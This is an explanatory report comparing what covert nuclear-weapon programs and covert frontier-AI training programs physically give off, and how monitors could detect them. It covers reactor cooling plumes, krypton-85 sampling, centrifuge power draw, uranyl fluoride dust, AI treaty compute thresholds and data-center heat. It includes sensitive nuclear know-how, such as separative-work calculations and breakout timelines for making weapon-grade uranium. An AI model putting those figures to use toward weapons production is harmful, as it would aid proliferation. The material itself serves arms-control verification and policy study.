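# Physical signatures of covert nuclear and covert AI programs

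## What a secret program must build, and what can be seen of it

A covert nuclear program is a state's secret effort to make nuclear weapons or to build plants that could produce the material for them. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea have all run such programs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear plants, has long experience looking for traces of them. A covert AI program, a newer concern, would be a state's secret effort to develop frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of what anyone can build.

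People who draft AI treaties draw on the nuclear precedent because nuclear and AI programs both need large amounts of scarce equipment, and equipment is easier to find than intentions. But the two kinds of program build different things in a different order, and outsiders can see more of one than of the other.

### What makes a signature useful

A signature is a physical or documentary trace that lets an outsider recognize an activity. Examples include warm water downstream of a reactor and an invoice for an unusual grade of steel. How useful a signature is to a monitor depends on how strong it is, how many innocent activities leave a similar trace, and how long it lasts.

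The strength of a trace is how much it stands out at the distance from which the monitor has to look. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that older gaseous-diffusion plants for enriching uranium used about 10,000 watts per square meter. A centrifuge plant doing the same job uses about 160, similar to a restaurant, and infrared imaging cannot pick it out.

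The more look-alike sites a monitor has to search, the less likely a flagged site is to be the real one. Suppose a method detects a real hidden site 90% of the time (its detection probability) and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites (its false alarm rate). If one of 1,000 sites is hidden, the method will flag about ten innocent sites, and any given flag has roughly an 8% chance of being right. If one of 100,000 sites is hidden, the same method will flag about 1,000 innocent sites, and the chance drops below 0.1%.

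A training run gives off heat only while it is running, whereas uranium particles can cling to a surface for years. Wood and colleagues mention reports that highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, had turned up on North Korean documents at a time when no evidence of an enrichment plant there had emerged. Such particles are decent evidence that somebody enriched uranium, but poor evidence of where.

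### From ore to weapon

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Mills turn the ore into a concentrate, and a conversion plant turns the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when gently heated. The state then needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction. There are two ways to produce it, and Wood and colleagues call its production the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

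Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. In a gas centrifuge, a thin cylinder spins at very high speed with uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6) inside. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and a circulating flow carries the slightly lighter gas to one end, where a pipe draws it off. A single machine separates only a little and handles milligrams of gas per second, so engineers join machines into cascades, in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the output. Even with first-generation machines, 30 to 40 stages in series are enough to reach weapons level, about 90% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched (HEU) from 20%.

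The other way is to make plutonium in a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium-239. Workers then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. They have to do this behind heavy shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state that takes this path can avoid enrichment.

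Both routes end in a workshop, where technicians convert the material to metal, machine it into shape and fit it with explosives, detonators and firing equipment. This stage needs far less industrial plant than the earlier ones. IAEA inspectors found a 15-page document in Iran about one of these steps, making uranium hemispheres.

Two units measure progress along this chain. One, the *significant quantity*, is the IAEA's approximate figure for the material in a first bomb: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU. As solid metal, the plutonium would be slightly larger than a soft-drink can, and the uranium, at 90% enrichment, about the size of a large water bottle.

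The *separative work unit* (SWU) measures the effort that goes into enrichment. It is not a unit of energy. It works more like person-hours on a building site, which count the labor in a house whatever tools the builders used. For a plant that takes in feed F and puts out product P and waste W, with uranium-235 fractions x_F, x_P and x_W, the separative work is

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)].

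With natural uranium as the feed and 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, the formula gives about 190 SWU for each kilogram of 90% HEU. One significant quantity therefore takes about 5,300 SWU and some six tonnes of natural uranium. More than half of that work goes into enriching the uranium from 0.7% to the roughly 3.5% used in power reactors. A state can legally hold a stock of reactor-grade uranium, for which this part of the work is already done.

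### From chip factory to weights

The AI chain starts in a chip factory, and very few firms control its early steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of where enforcement of an AI treaty would break down, describes these steps. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins processor to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory.

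The finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into a data center, a building designed mainly to supply electricity and remove heat. The chips train the model there by processing a vast body of data for weeks or months and gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The finished weights are stored in a file. Running the finished model, called inference, also requires chips, a few for one user and a great many for millions of users.

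AI chips come in many makes and generations, so analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One H100 and its share of the server draw roughly a kilowatt around the clock, about as much as a small electric heater.

The size of a training run is measured in *FLOP*, the number of single arithmetic operations it performs. If all eight billion people did one sum a second without sleeping, they would need about four million years to do 10^24. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of computation, and some of the proposals below limit both speed and total FLOP.

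The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* explains why monitors should track computing hardware rather than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale AI development requires this hardware, which takes up physical space and can be counted, and about 90% of the most advanced chips come from one company. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, and so is the finished model. A second copy of a model needs only a hard drive, whereas a second bomb needs another 8 kg of plutonium, which must be produced, guarded and stored, and which stays radioactive. A nuclear inspector who arrives late can therefore still look for the plutonium, but a late AI inspector may find the chips and be unable to tell from outside where the weights have gone.

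### What counts as cheating

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most of the world's states have made a legally binding promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept IAEA safeguards, which include accounting for their nuclear material, inspections and monitoring. In return, they were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament by the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so their secret programs did not breach the treaty.

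A member state can be in breach long before it has a bomb. Iran was in breach when it failed to report its enrichment experiments of 1999 and 2002, even though by its own account they involved only small amounts of UF6. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal to cooperate with verification can itself raise a presumption of guilt. This greatly helps the monitor, who does not have to find a bomb, because an undeclared building or a refusal of access may be enough to open a case.

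Wood and colleagues describe two ways to cheat with centrifuges. In a *breakout*, the state turns a declared plant to weapons work. Because each machine holds only a few grams of gas, a cascade built for reactor fuel can take its own product back in as feed and start making HEU within days. They estimate that 1,968 early Pakistani-type machines, fed uranium enriched to 3.5%, could make 90 kg of HEU in a year, about three significant quantities. The other way is to build a secret plant. Baker and colleagues divide AI violations similarly. A state might misuse a declared data center, or it might keep hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips.

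That division depends on a duty to declare, which does not exist for AI. No treaty in force limits the training of AI models. A government that trains a frontier model in an unmarked building today may be breaking export-control rules if it smuggled in the chips, but it is not breaking any arms-control agreement. "Covert AI program" can therefore mean either work that violates an agreement states may one day sign or work that a state hides from its rivals now. For now, the monitor is an intelligence service with no declarations to check and no right of entry, and a refusal to admit visitors proves nothing.

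### Where proposed agreements draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing an international AI agreement. Four focus on verification methods and do not specify a limit. The other four set a *compute threshold*, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. These four are a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, a plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

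The thresholds are easy to convert into numbers of chips. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 100 of them running at full speed for ten million seconds (just under four months) would perform about 10^24 operations.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Licensing or monitoring above | H100s needed to reach the ban in four months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 100 |
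| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none stated | 1,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 |

The last column is a minimum, since real training runs get well under the rated speed out of their chips. What the monitor must look for ranges from one of the larger industrial sites in a country, under the loosest limits, to something that fits in a 12-meter container, by Koopmanschap and Barten's account, under the strictest. Scher and colleagues would also monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Miotti and colleagues combine their 10^27 limit with a speed limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. The speed limit would constrain a developer first, because a run at the permitted speed would take three years to reach the total.

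Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for "thousands" of chips running for months, which amounts to 10^25 FLOP or more. The strictest ban has a threshold below that range.

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and the designer's skill, so the IAEA can use one round figure for decades. But the computing power needed for a dangerous AI model falls as algorithms improve, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect any computing threshold to need lowering over time. Each reduction makes the smallest forbidden facility smaller.

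Government talks are nowhere near this detailed. The most relevant are between the United States and China, which held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 alongside trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, in nearly identical statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to swap methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

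President Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides set 27 November for the next round of the dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. Neither government has announced anything that would oblige it to declare a data center or cap a training run. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

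## Nuclear plants: what reactors and centrifuges give off

A monitor has to catch a covert weapon program while it is making plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU). Technicians can do the final assembly in an office building, underground, or "even in a big kitchen", as Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, said in a 2018 interview for MIT News' *Explained*. The plants that make the material are easier to detect because they run for months, consume power or produce heat, and release a little gas and dust.

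The heat a nuclear plant gives off depends on how it makes bomb material. Making one significant quantity a year, enough for one bomb, takes a reactor that produces about 30 megawatts (MW) of heat, a gaseous-diffusion plant that draws about 1.4 MW of electricity, or a modern centrifuge plant that draws about 30 kilowatts. The reactor gives off about a thousand times as much heat as the centrifuge plant.

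### Reactors

A running reactor needs constant cooling or its fuel melts, and the cooling equipment is large. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, listed the cooling systems of the reactors that made plutonium for the world's weapons. Some take in river water and return it hot. Others cool the water in an artificial pond or in cooling towers, which can be tens of meters high.

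Most cooling towers work by evaporation. Nearly saturated air leaves the tower and forms a white plume when it meets the cooler air outside. An American spy satellite photographed the towers of two plutonium reactors at Seversk in Siberia on 15 September 1971. Vapor is visible inside and above the towers, although the picture shows little detail smaller than two meters. Commercial satellites reached comparable sharpness in 1999. Zhang and von Hippel calculated that towers like those at Seversk would produce plumes 50 to 500 meters long on a 20 °C day with 80% humidity, depending on how stable the air is. The range falls to 20 to 200 meters at 50% humidity.

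Thermal infrared images, which record heat, can show warm water but are much coarser than visible-light images. Each thermal pixel from Landsat-5, an American satellite launched in 1984, averages the temperature over a square 120 meters on a side, and the images don't show differences smaller than 0.5 to 1 °C. Landsat-5 could still detect a warm plume in Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals, which received cooling water from the Soviet plutonium complex at Ozersk. The plume was up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake in 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in 1993.

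The two Seversk reactors ran at 1,200 and 1,900 MW. For a much smaller reactor of 30 MW, detection depends on where the heat goes. A cooling pond needs roughly 2 to 8 square kilometers per 1,000 MW, according to the handbooks that Zhang and von Hippel cite, so a 30 MW reactor would need 6 to 24 hectares of warm water. That is 4 to 17 Landsat-5 pixels, which a monitor should be able to see. Heat released into a river is harder to detect. The same reactor would heat about half a cubic meter of water a second by 15 °C, and many rivers are big enough to dilute that warmth below what the sensor can register. Vapor plumes are also harder to see in dry air, where they vanish quickly. Israel's Dimona reactor, at an estimated 70 MW, stands in a desert, and Zhang and von Hippel thought commercial satellites would struggle to confirm a shutdown there. At Pakistan's similar-sized Khushab reactor, an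 image from February 2000 shows only faint vapor over some of the vents.

Heat is also an ambiguous signature. Coal-fired power stations have cooling towers too, and civilian power reactors produce plutonium in normal operation. Frequent shutdowns would reveal a misused power reactor, since fuel for weapon-grade plutonium spends much less time in the reactor than ordinary fuel does. A satellite that returns every few days can detect these shutdowns because even a short irradiation lasts several weeks.

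Reactors also leak traces of radioactive xenon and krypton. Fission produces both, and a little escapes because these noble gases hardly react with anything. American aircraft sampled the air over Germany for xenon near the end of the Second World War (Schoeppner, 2018, *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*). Xenon-133 has a half-life of 5.2 days, so finding it means there was recent nuclear activity nearby or upwind. But the source may not be a covert reactor, since ordinary power reactors, nuclear tests and medical isotope production also release radioactive xenon. By the time workers cut open the used fuel to extract its plutonium, the xenon has decayed, but krypton-85, with a half-life of 10.8 years, remains.

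### Reprocessing plants and krypton-85

A reprocessing plant does not give off much heat. Schoeppner finds that its indoor fuel pools, heavy concrete halls, tall stacks and waste tanks do not reliably distinguish it from other industrial sites, although the thick walls may be visible in satellite images during construction. Nobody has publicly identified the plant that would have handled fuel from the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Satellite images are more useful once the monitor knows which building to watch. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, inferred that a new reprocessing plant in China's Gansu province had probably started work because equipment beside it had periodically released steam since January 2026.

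The distinctive trace is krypton-85, which stays in the fuel until workers chop and dissolve the rods, then goes up the stack. It does not stick to filters, and rain does not wash it out of the air. According to an IAEA estimate that Schoeppner reproduces, fuel holding 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium also holds about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, all of which reaches the air in routine operation. By comparison, 8% of the iodine-129 escapes, as do about three parts in a billion of the cesium-137.

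How far away a sampler can stand and still notice depends on how fast the plant works. Schoeppner collected measurements from the Karlsruhe plant in Germany and the Tokai plant in Japan:

| Distance | Smallest detectable rate of plutonium separation | Time to separate 8 kg at that rate | Plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 km | 2 g a week | about 80 years | Karlsruhe |
| 5 km | 40 g a week | about 4 years | Karlsruhe |
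| 40 km | 200 g a week | about 1 year | Karlsruhe |
| 60 km | 6,300 g a week | about 10 days | Tokai |
| 130 km | 1,000 g a week | about 2 months | Karlsruhe |

The Tokai row shows that the table's results depend on the site. The sampler at Tokai was closer than the farthest one at Karlsruhe, yet the Tokai plant had to work more than six times as fast to be detectable. Schoeppner attributes this to local wind patterns.

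The figures also seem to assume that the wind carries the plume to the sampler, which often doesn't happen. Weekly samples taken around Karlsruhe between 1985 and 1988, while the plant was separating 4 kg of plutonium a week, revealed the activity 80 to 90% of the time at less than a kilometer, 70% at 5 km, 40% at 39 km and 15% at 130 km. The false alarm rate stayed below 3.5% at distances up to 40 km. Weapon-grade fuel would release about half as much krypton per kilogram of plutonium as Karlsruhe's fuel did, so a weapon program would have to separate 8 kg a week to be detected at the same rates.

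A monitor 130 km away with a 15% chance of detecting the plant each week would have an 80% chance of at least one detection after ten weeks, if the weeks are independent. By then the plant would have separated ten significant quantities. A smaller plant would take longer to separate the same amount, which would give the monitor more weeks to detect it, but the signal would be weaker each week.

Borders make detection harder, because the best place for a sampler is usually inside the suspected country. Schoeppner modeled Dimona separating 18 kg of plutonium a year and found that a detector in southwestern Jordan would pick up its emissions on about 10% of days. He expects emissions from North Korea's Yongbyon plant to be undetectable abroad unless the plant separates about 8 kg a week. For both sites, he concludes that two or three stations in the main wind directions could verify that reprocessing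 had stopped, and that stations inside the country would do this much better. The method cannot measure how much plutonium a working plant separates, because the releases and the wind are too uncertain.

Other traces are detectable only at shorter distances. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, can be detected in air up to about 10 km from plants that reprocess more than 15 significant quantities a year. Ordinary water contains 0.1 to 0.9 becquerels of tritium per liter (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), but samples from the Rhône below the French site at Marcoule contained 1 to 10, and samples from right next to the site contained 20 to 50. Rivers carry tritium away, so a reading there indicates something about recent operations, whereas in a lake old and new tritium mix.

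The main obstacle to detecting plants by their krypton-85 is the krypton-85 already in the air. Plants have been releasing it since 1944, and it leaves the atmosphere only by decaying. Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015) put the background at about 1.5 becquerels per cubic meter in the Northern Hemisphere and 1.3 in the Southern. In *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing*, Kemp and Schlosser (2008) analyzed air from Tsukuba for signs of the Tokai plant. They recommended counting a sample as a detection only if it exceeds the background by at least 0.14 becquerels per cubic meter, or about a tenth.

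The krypton-85 background is harder to work with because it fluctuates. Air in Freiburg, in southwestern Germany, shows repeated peaks well above the baseline, mostly from the large civilian plants at La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. A monitor who sees such a peak has to work out whether a known plant caused it. Schoeppner and Glaser (2016), in *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing*, concluded that today's background severely limits the detection of small and medium separation rates, which are the rates a new covert program would have.

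### Gaseous diffusion plants

In gaseous diffusion, compressors push UF6 through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. According to Wood and colleagues, one stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.004, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for a centrifuge. A diffusion plant therefore needs thousands of stages, each with machinery that turns electricity into heat.

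The resulting plants were among the largest roofed buildings in the world. The American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, had about 4,000 stages in three buildings, with about 37 hectares of roof in total. It typically drew about 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear power station. The gas has to stay hot, usually above 70 °C, to keep it from condensing. The buildings pulled in outside air and blew it out through roof vents.

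Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, tested whether an enrichment plant's heat was visible from orbit. He started with about 200 archived Landsat-5 images from 1988 to 1998 and picked two of the 50 that weren't cloudy or corrupted. On a cold, breezy morning in February 1991, the roofs were 11 to 12 °C warmer than the average of their surroundings. On a calm morning in March 1994, they were 18 to 22 °C warmer. He estimated that a breeze of 15 miles per hour could cool the roofs by about 15 °C. Sunshine can warm them by 10 to 15 °C, so even an idle building would look warm in daylight. But the machinery alone should warm the roofs by at least 5 to 6 °C on a hot summer day, and usually by 10 to 15 °C, which is more than the few degrees of error in his data.

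Bernstein then tried the harder task of detecting a partial shutdown. By 1994 the operators had shut down 85 to 90% of the stages in one of the three buildings. Its roof was 4 °C cooler than that of the warmest building, compared with less than 1 °C in 1991. The image processing could have produced 2 °C of that difference, and Bernstein did not conclude that he had detected the shutdown. He thought thermal images could help inspectors decide when to visit or let them visit less often, but could not verify compliance on their own.

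Whether a plant can be recognized in a thermal image depends on its size as well as its power. Bernstein used ten pixels as a rough minimum for recognizing an operating plant. The Chinese plant at Lanzhou covers about six Landsat-5 pixels, and Zhang and von Hippel found no trace of it in a thermal image from February 1989. They could not tell whether the plant was off or too faint to detect. A visible-light image from February 2000 was more useful. It showed no plumes from the plant's cooling towers, but it did show vapor at the coal-fired station next door.

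Wood and colleagues' figure of 10,000 watts per square meter for diffusion plants looks high beside the roughly 2,600 that Zhang and von Hippel calculated for Portsmouth at its usual load. Even the lower figure is 16 times the 160 watts per square meter of a typical centrifuge plant. But a diffusion plant making one significant quantity a year would need only 1.4 MW, less than a five-hundredth of what Portsmouth used. Diffusion plants were conspicuous partly because the states that built them wanted dozens or hundreds of bombs and so built them large.

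### How much power centrifuges need

The electricity for one significant quantity follows from two numbers: the separative work, and the energy each SWU costs.

Power = (SWU per year × kWh per SWU) ÷ 8,760 hours

The 5,300 SWU worked out earlier rounds to 5,000, the rule of thumb in Boyer's (2014) Los Alamos lecture, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*. The amount varies because a state with plenty of uranium can save work by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, while a state short of uranium has to do more work to extract it. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, puts the range at 3,500 to 7,000 SWU for 25 kg of 90% HEU, so every power figure below could be off by up to 40% either way.

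At Bernstein's figure of 2,400 kWh per SWU, producing 5,000 SWU in a year by gaseous diffusion takes 12 million kWh, or 1.37 MW running continuously. Zhang and von Hippel's range of 2,300 to 3,000 kWh per SWU gives 1.3 to 1.7 MW.

The electricity a centrifuge uses per SWU depends on the machine. Boyer says that centrifuges use one-fiftieth of the electricity of diffusion, which works out at 48 kWh per SWU. Zhang and von Hippel (2000) gave 100 to 300 kWh. In *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, Habib (2007) put the P-2, the second Pakistani model, at 200 watts and 5 SWU a year. A thousand of them would draw 200 kW and produce 5,000 SWU a year, which implies about 350 kWh per SWU.

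| Technology | Energy per SWU | Constant power for 5,000 SWU in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,400 kWh | 1,370 kW |
| P-2 centrifuges | about 350 kWh | 200 kW |
| Centrifuges, range given in 2000 | 100 to 300 kWh | 57 to 171 kW |
| Modern centrifuges | about 48 kWh | 27 kW |

The ratio of fifty therefore overstates the saving a covert program is likely to achieve. A state building its first secret plant is more likely to have something like the P-2, which uses about a seventh as much electricity as diffusion. The higher consumption hardly helps a monitor, because 200 kilowatts is an unremarkable load for a small workshop of 500 square meters, Habib's estimate of the floor area. The same load would power 200 H100 AI chips at a kilowatt each.

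Sharper thermal cameras would not help much. Zhang and von Hippel scaled the floor area of Pakistan's Kahuta plant, which made HEU for its weapons, from a Dutch plant at Almelo and got 650 to 1,100 square meters, less than a tenth of a Landsat-5 pixel. Better resolution would make such a building visible, but it would give off only a few times as much heat per square meter as an American office block, as many other buildings do. Almelo had a capacity of 200,000 SWU a year, enough to make about 40 significant quantities of HEU annually. Thermal images of Almelo and its sister plant at Gronau in Germany, taken in July 1992, showed no convincing signal from either. The analysts could not rule out that both plants were idle that day, but thought it more likely that the roofs were too cool to stand out.

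### Leaks and motors

Most of the pipes in a centrifuge plant run below atmospheric pressure, so a crack lets air in and very little UF6 out. Wood and colleagues consider the remaining emissions undetectable beyond a few kilometers, and therefore of little use for finding a plant whose location is unknown. Swipe sampling inside a building is far more sensitive, but inspectors must first know which building to enter.

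Habib looked for a signal from the centrifuges' electric motors. The alternating current that drives each motor creates a magnetic field that oscillates at the same frequency, which he estimated at about 4,000 times a second for a P-2. He tested his model on a computer fan and found that the field weakened with the 2.9th power of distance, close to the third power that theory predicts. The background at this frequency comes mostly from lightning. About 2,000 thunderstorms are in progress around the world at any time. The background was ten times stronger in measurements from Colorado than in those from California.

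Habib calculated that a plant of 1,000 unshielded P-2 machines could be detected from 1 km away against the Colorado noise and from 2.1 km against the Californian. The distance was 0.65 to 1.4 km for 100 machines and 1.4 to 3.1 km for 10,000. He summarizes the results as 0.5 to 3 km. Making the plant ten times larger increases the distance by only about half. The motors do not run in step, so ten times as many produce only about three times the field, and the field weakens with the cube of the distance.

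A sensor with a range of 2.1 km covers about 14 square kilometers, so a country of a million square kilometers, about the size of Egypt, would need more than 70,000 of them. With a range of 1 km, it would need over 300,000. The method might help a monitor choose between a few suspect buildings, but it cannot be used to search a country, and Habib reaches the same conclusion about long-range detection.

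### Looking for the conversion plant

Kemp's 2008 paper addresses the same difficulty by proposing a search for secret conversion plants, which make the UF6 gas that centrifuges need. If the IAEA accounts for all the UF6 from declared plants, a state with secret centrifuges has to buy the gas on the black market or make it in a secret conversion plant. Finding such a plant would be strong evidence of secret enrichment. A conversion plant also leaks more than a centrifuge plant, because its pipes carry UF6 above atmospheric pressure.

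Escaped UF6 reacts at once with moisture in the air:

UF6 + 2 H2O → UO2F2 + 4 HF

The hydrogen fluoride (HF) soon sticks to whatever it touches. The uranyl fluoride (UO2F2) forms a fine dust that can stay in the air for 4 to 40 days. Uranyl fluoride is a better marker than uranium alone, because ordinary rock contains 1.7 parts per million of uranium and wind-blown dust carries uranium everywhere. Natural uranium is usually an oxide, and Kemp knows of no natural source of UF6, so finding uranyl fluoride indicates industrial activity.

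Kemp then estimated how much of it there would be. His reference plant converts about 12.5 tonnes of uranium to UF6 a year, enough for one weapon. He assumed it would leak at the same rate as an American plant of the 1960s, which lost 0.24 grams of uranium for every kilogram it processed, because a proliferator's plant might be no better. That gives about 10 grams of UF6 a day. He fed this into a weather model, with the source in Texas in January 2003, to calculate the concentrations downwind.

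At 200 to 400 km, uranyl fluoride concentrations were between a ten-millionth and a billionth of a microgram per cubic meter, and at 500 to 1,000 km they were typically a billionth or less. City air holds about 100 micrograms of dust per cubic meter, so at 200 to 300 km about one part in a billion of the dust on a filter would be uranyl fluoride. In clean countryside, with 4 micrograms of dust, the share could be 25 times higher. In a desert, where dust can exceed 1,000 micrograms, it would be at least 10 times lower.

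If that were measurable, it would work much better than any search for the centrifuges themselves. A sampler that can detect the dust from 200 km away could in principle cover 125,000 square kilometers, so eight could cover the million-square-kilometer country above. In practice, the network would need many more, because the wind carries the dust in one direction at a time.

Kemp names three conditions for this to work. The assumed leak rate, which comes from a single plant, has to be about right. Known conversion plants in the region must not produce a background of their own. Somebody also has to develop a sensitive enough instrument. He lists methods that reach one part in a billion or better on other substances, but could not find one that would certainly work for uranyl fluoride in mixed dust. His maps also use fairly favorable weather, as about 70% of the simulated periods were worse.

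Accidents would release far more than routine operation. Kemp modeled a 200 kg spill, and the plume at 400 to 800 km was still ten thousand times more concentrated than the best routine reading at 200 to 400 km. But he could not say how often a small plant would have such an accident. Scaling from American records gives one in 600 years, though most American plants have had one at some point, and a novice crew might have one early. A monitor therefore cannot rely on an accident to reveal a plant.

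Ten years later the instrument still did not exist. Kemp told MIT News that he wanted to develop it with colleagues. He described solar-powered boxes scattered across a country, each blowing air over a sensor, with weather data used to trace a detection back to a few buildings. He said the required sensitivity was "exceedingly high".

### Sampling the air of a whole country

The IAEA has studied wide-area environmental sampling, which means collecting air, water, soil or vegetation across a region to check for undeclared nuclear work. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplement to safeguards agreements that gives inspectors wider access, allows this sampling if the IAEA's Board of Governors approves.

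The agency's own study dates from the late 1990s. According to Schoeppner's summary, the part on reprocessing covered krypton-85 and isotopes of strontium, iodine and cesium, and included two field trials around reprocessing plants. It concluded that air sampling is in most cases more likely to succeed than soil or water sampling, because concentrations in soil are usually too low to detect and results from water vary too much with geography and with how the plant discharges its waste. For krypton, the plan was for a network of fixed stations, with the number depending on the area, the separation rate and the desired detection probability. This proved too expensive for large areas. Covering only selected places is cheaper but, as Habib points out, leaves gaps in coverage.

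Schoeppner's alternative is to take samples at constantly changing random locations and analyze them in a laboratory. He calculates that some 50 samples a day would detect significant reprocessing with 90% probability across 10 million square kilometers, about the area of China. At that rate, a plant that separates only one or two weapons' worth a year would escape detection half the time, and detecting it with 90% probability would take about 150 samples a day. Searching only areas with roads and power lines would reduce the number. Ending civilian reprocessing would also reduce it, because the background would then decline over the following decades.

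Kemp and Schlosser give a theoretical false-positive rate of 0.05% for their threshold, so measurement error alone would cause about nine false alarms a year at 50 samples a day, and 27 at 150. Plumes from known plants would cause more. A monitor could handle a few dozen alarms a year if it could send someone to take more samples, but this would be much harder without a right of entry.

This calculation applies only to reprocessing. There is no equivalent for centrifuges, because their emissions are so small and nobody has yet built Kemp's sensor for the conversion plant.

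### Which signatures deserve their reputation

Krypton-85 was used during the Cold War to estimate Soviet plutonium production. British and American intelligence worked on the problem from 1945 to 1958. British Canberra bombers with compressors in their bomb bays flew secret missions over Soviet territory, usually above 6 km, and filled pressure bottles with air for analysis in Britain. In the 1980s independent American scientists estimated the entire Soviet plutonium stock from published krypton measurements by subtracting the known American contribution and correcting for decay. These efforts succeeded under conditions that a new covert program would not offer. The Soviet plants were enormous and known to exist, and in the early years the air held almost no krypton-85 from other sources.

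Krypton-85 measured at stations within a few tens of kilometers is now a good way to check that a known plant has stopped, but it is mediocre for finding a small unknown plant. Reactor heat best deserves its reputation, though a 30 MW reactor on a big river or in dry air can be hard to detect while running. A monitor may still recognize such a reactor during construction, which is not true of a centrifuge plant. The hot roofs of diffusion plants deserved their fame but are now of little use, since Wood and colleagues counted only two surviving plants in 2008 and expected centrifuges to replace both soon.

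Centrifuge plants emit nothing that a monitor can use to search for them, and most new covert programs since the 1980s have chosen centrifuges. In Kemp's view, the most powerful insights into Iran's centrifuge program, for example, came from traditional intelligence rather than from IAEA inspections. The nuclear work that is easy to detect is therefore mostly large-scale plutonium production.

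## AI data centers: buildings, cooling, heat and power

A centrifuge plant is hard to find because it uses so little power, but a data center full of AI chips uses a great deal and turns all of it into heat. Every time a transistor switches, a small electric charge flows through a resistance and warms the silicon. An aluminum smelter stores some of the energy it uses in the metal it makes, but the result of a computation holds almost no energy, so a data center that takes in 10 megawatts (MW) gives off 10 MW of heat.

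This heat has to leave the building quickly. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 MW and fit in roughly 2,000 square meters, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If the cooling stopped in a hall of that size with a five-meter ceiling, the air would at first warm by almost 1 °C a second, not counting the heat absorbed by the equipment and walls. Removing the heat with outside air that leaves 10 °C warmer than it arrived would take about 800 cubic meters of air a second. Evaporative cooling needs less air but uses about four liters of water a second. Both methods usually require large outdoor machinery that satellites can photograph.

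Data centers also use a lot of power for their size. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) covers 403 "hyperscale" sites, which are very large and mostly serve cloud companies. The median building has 20,400 square meters of floor, and the median power density is 1.56 kilowatts per square meter, about ten times Wood and colleagues' figure for a centrifuge plant. The hall of 10,000 H100s would have about three times the hyperscale median density.

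### Reading a site from above

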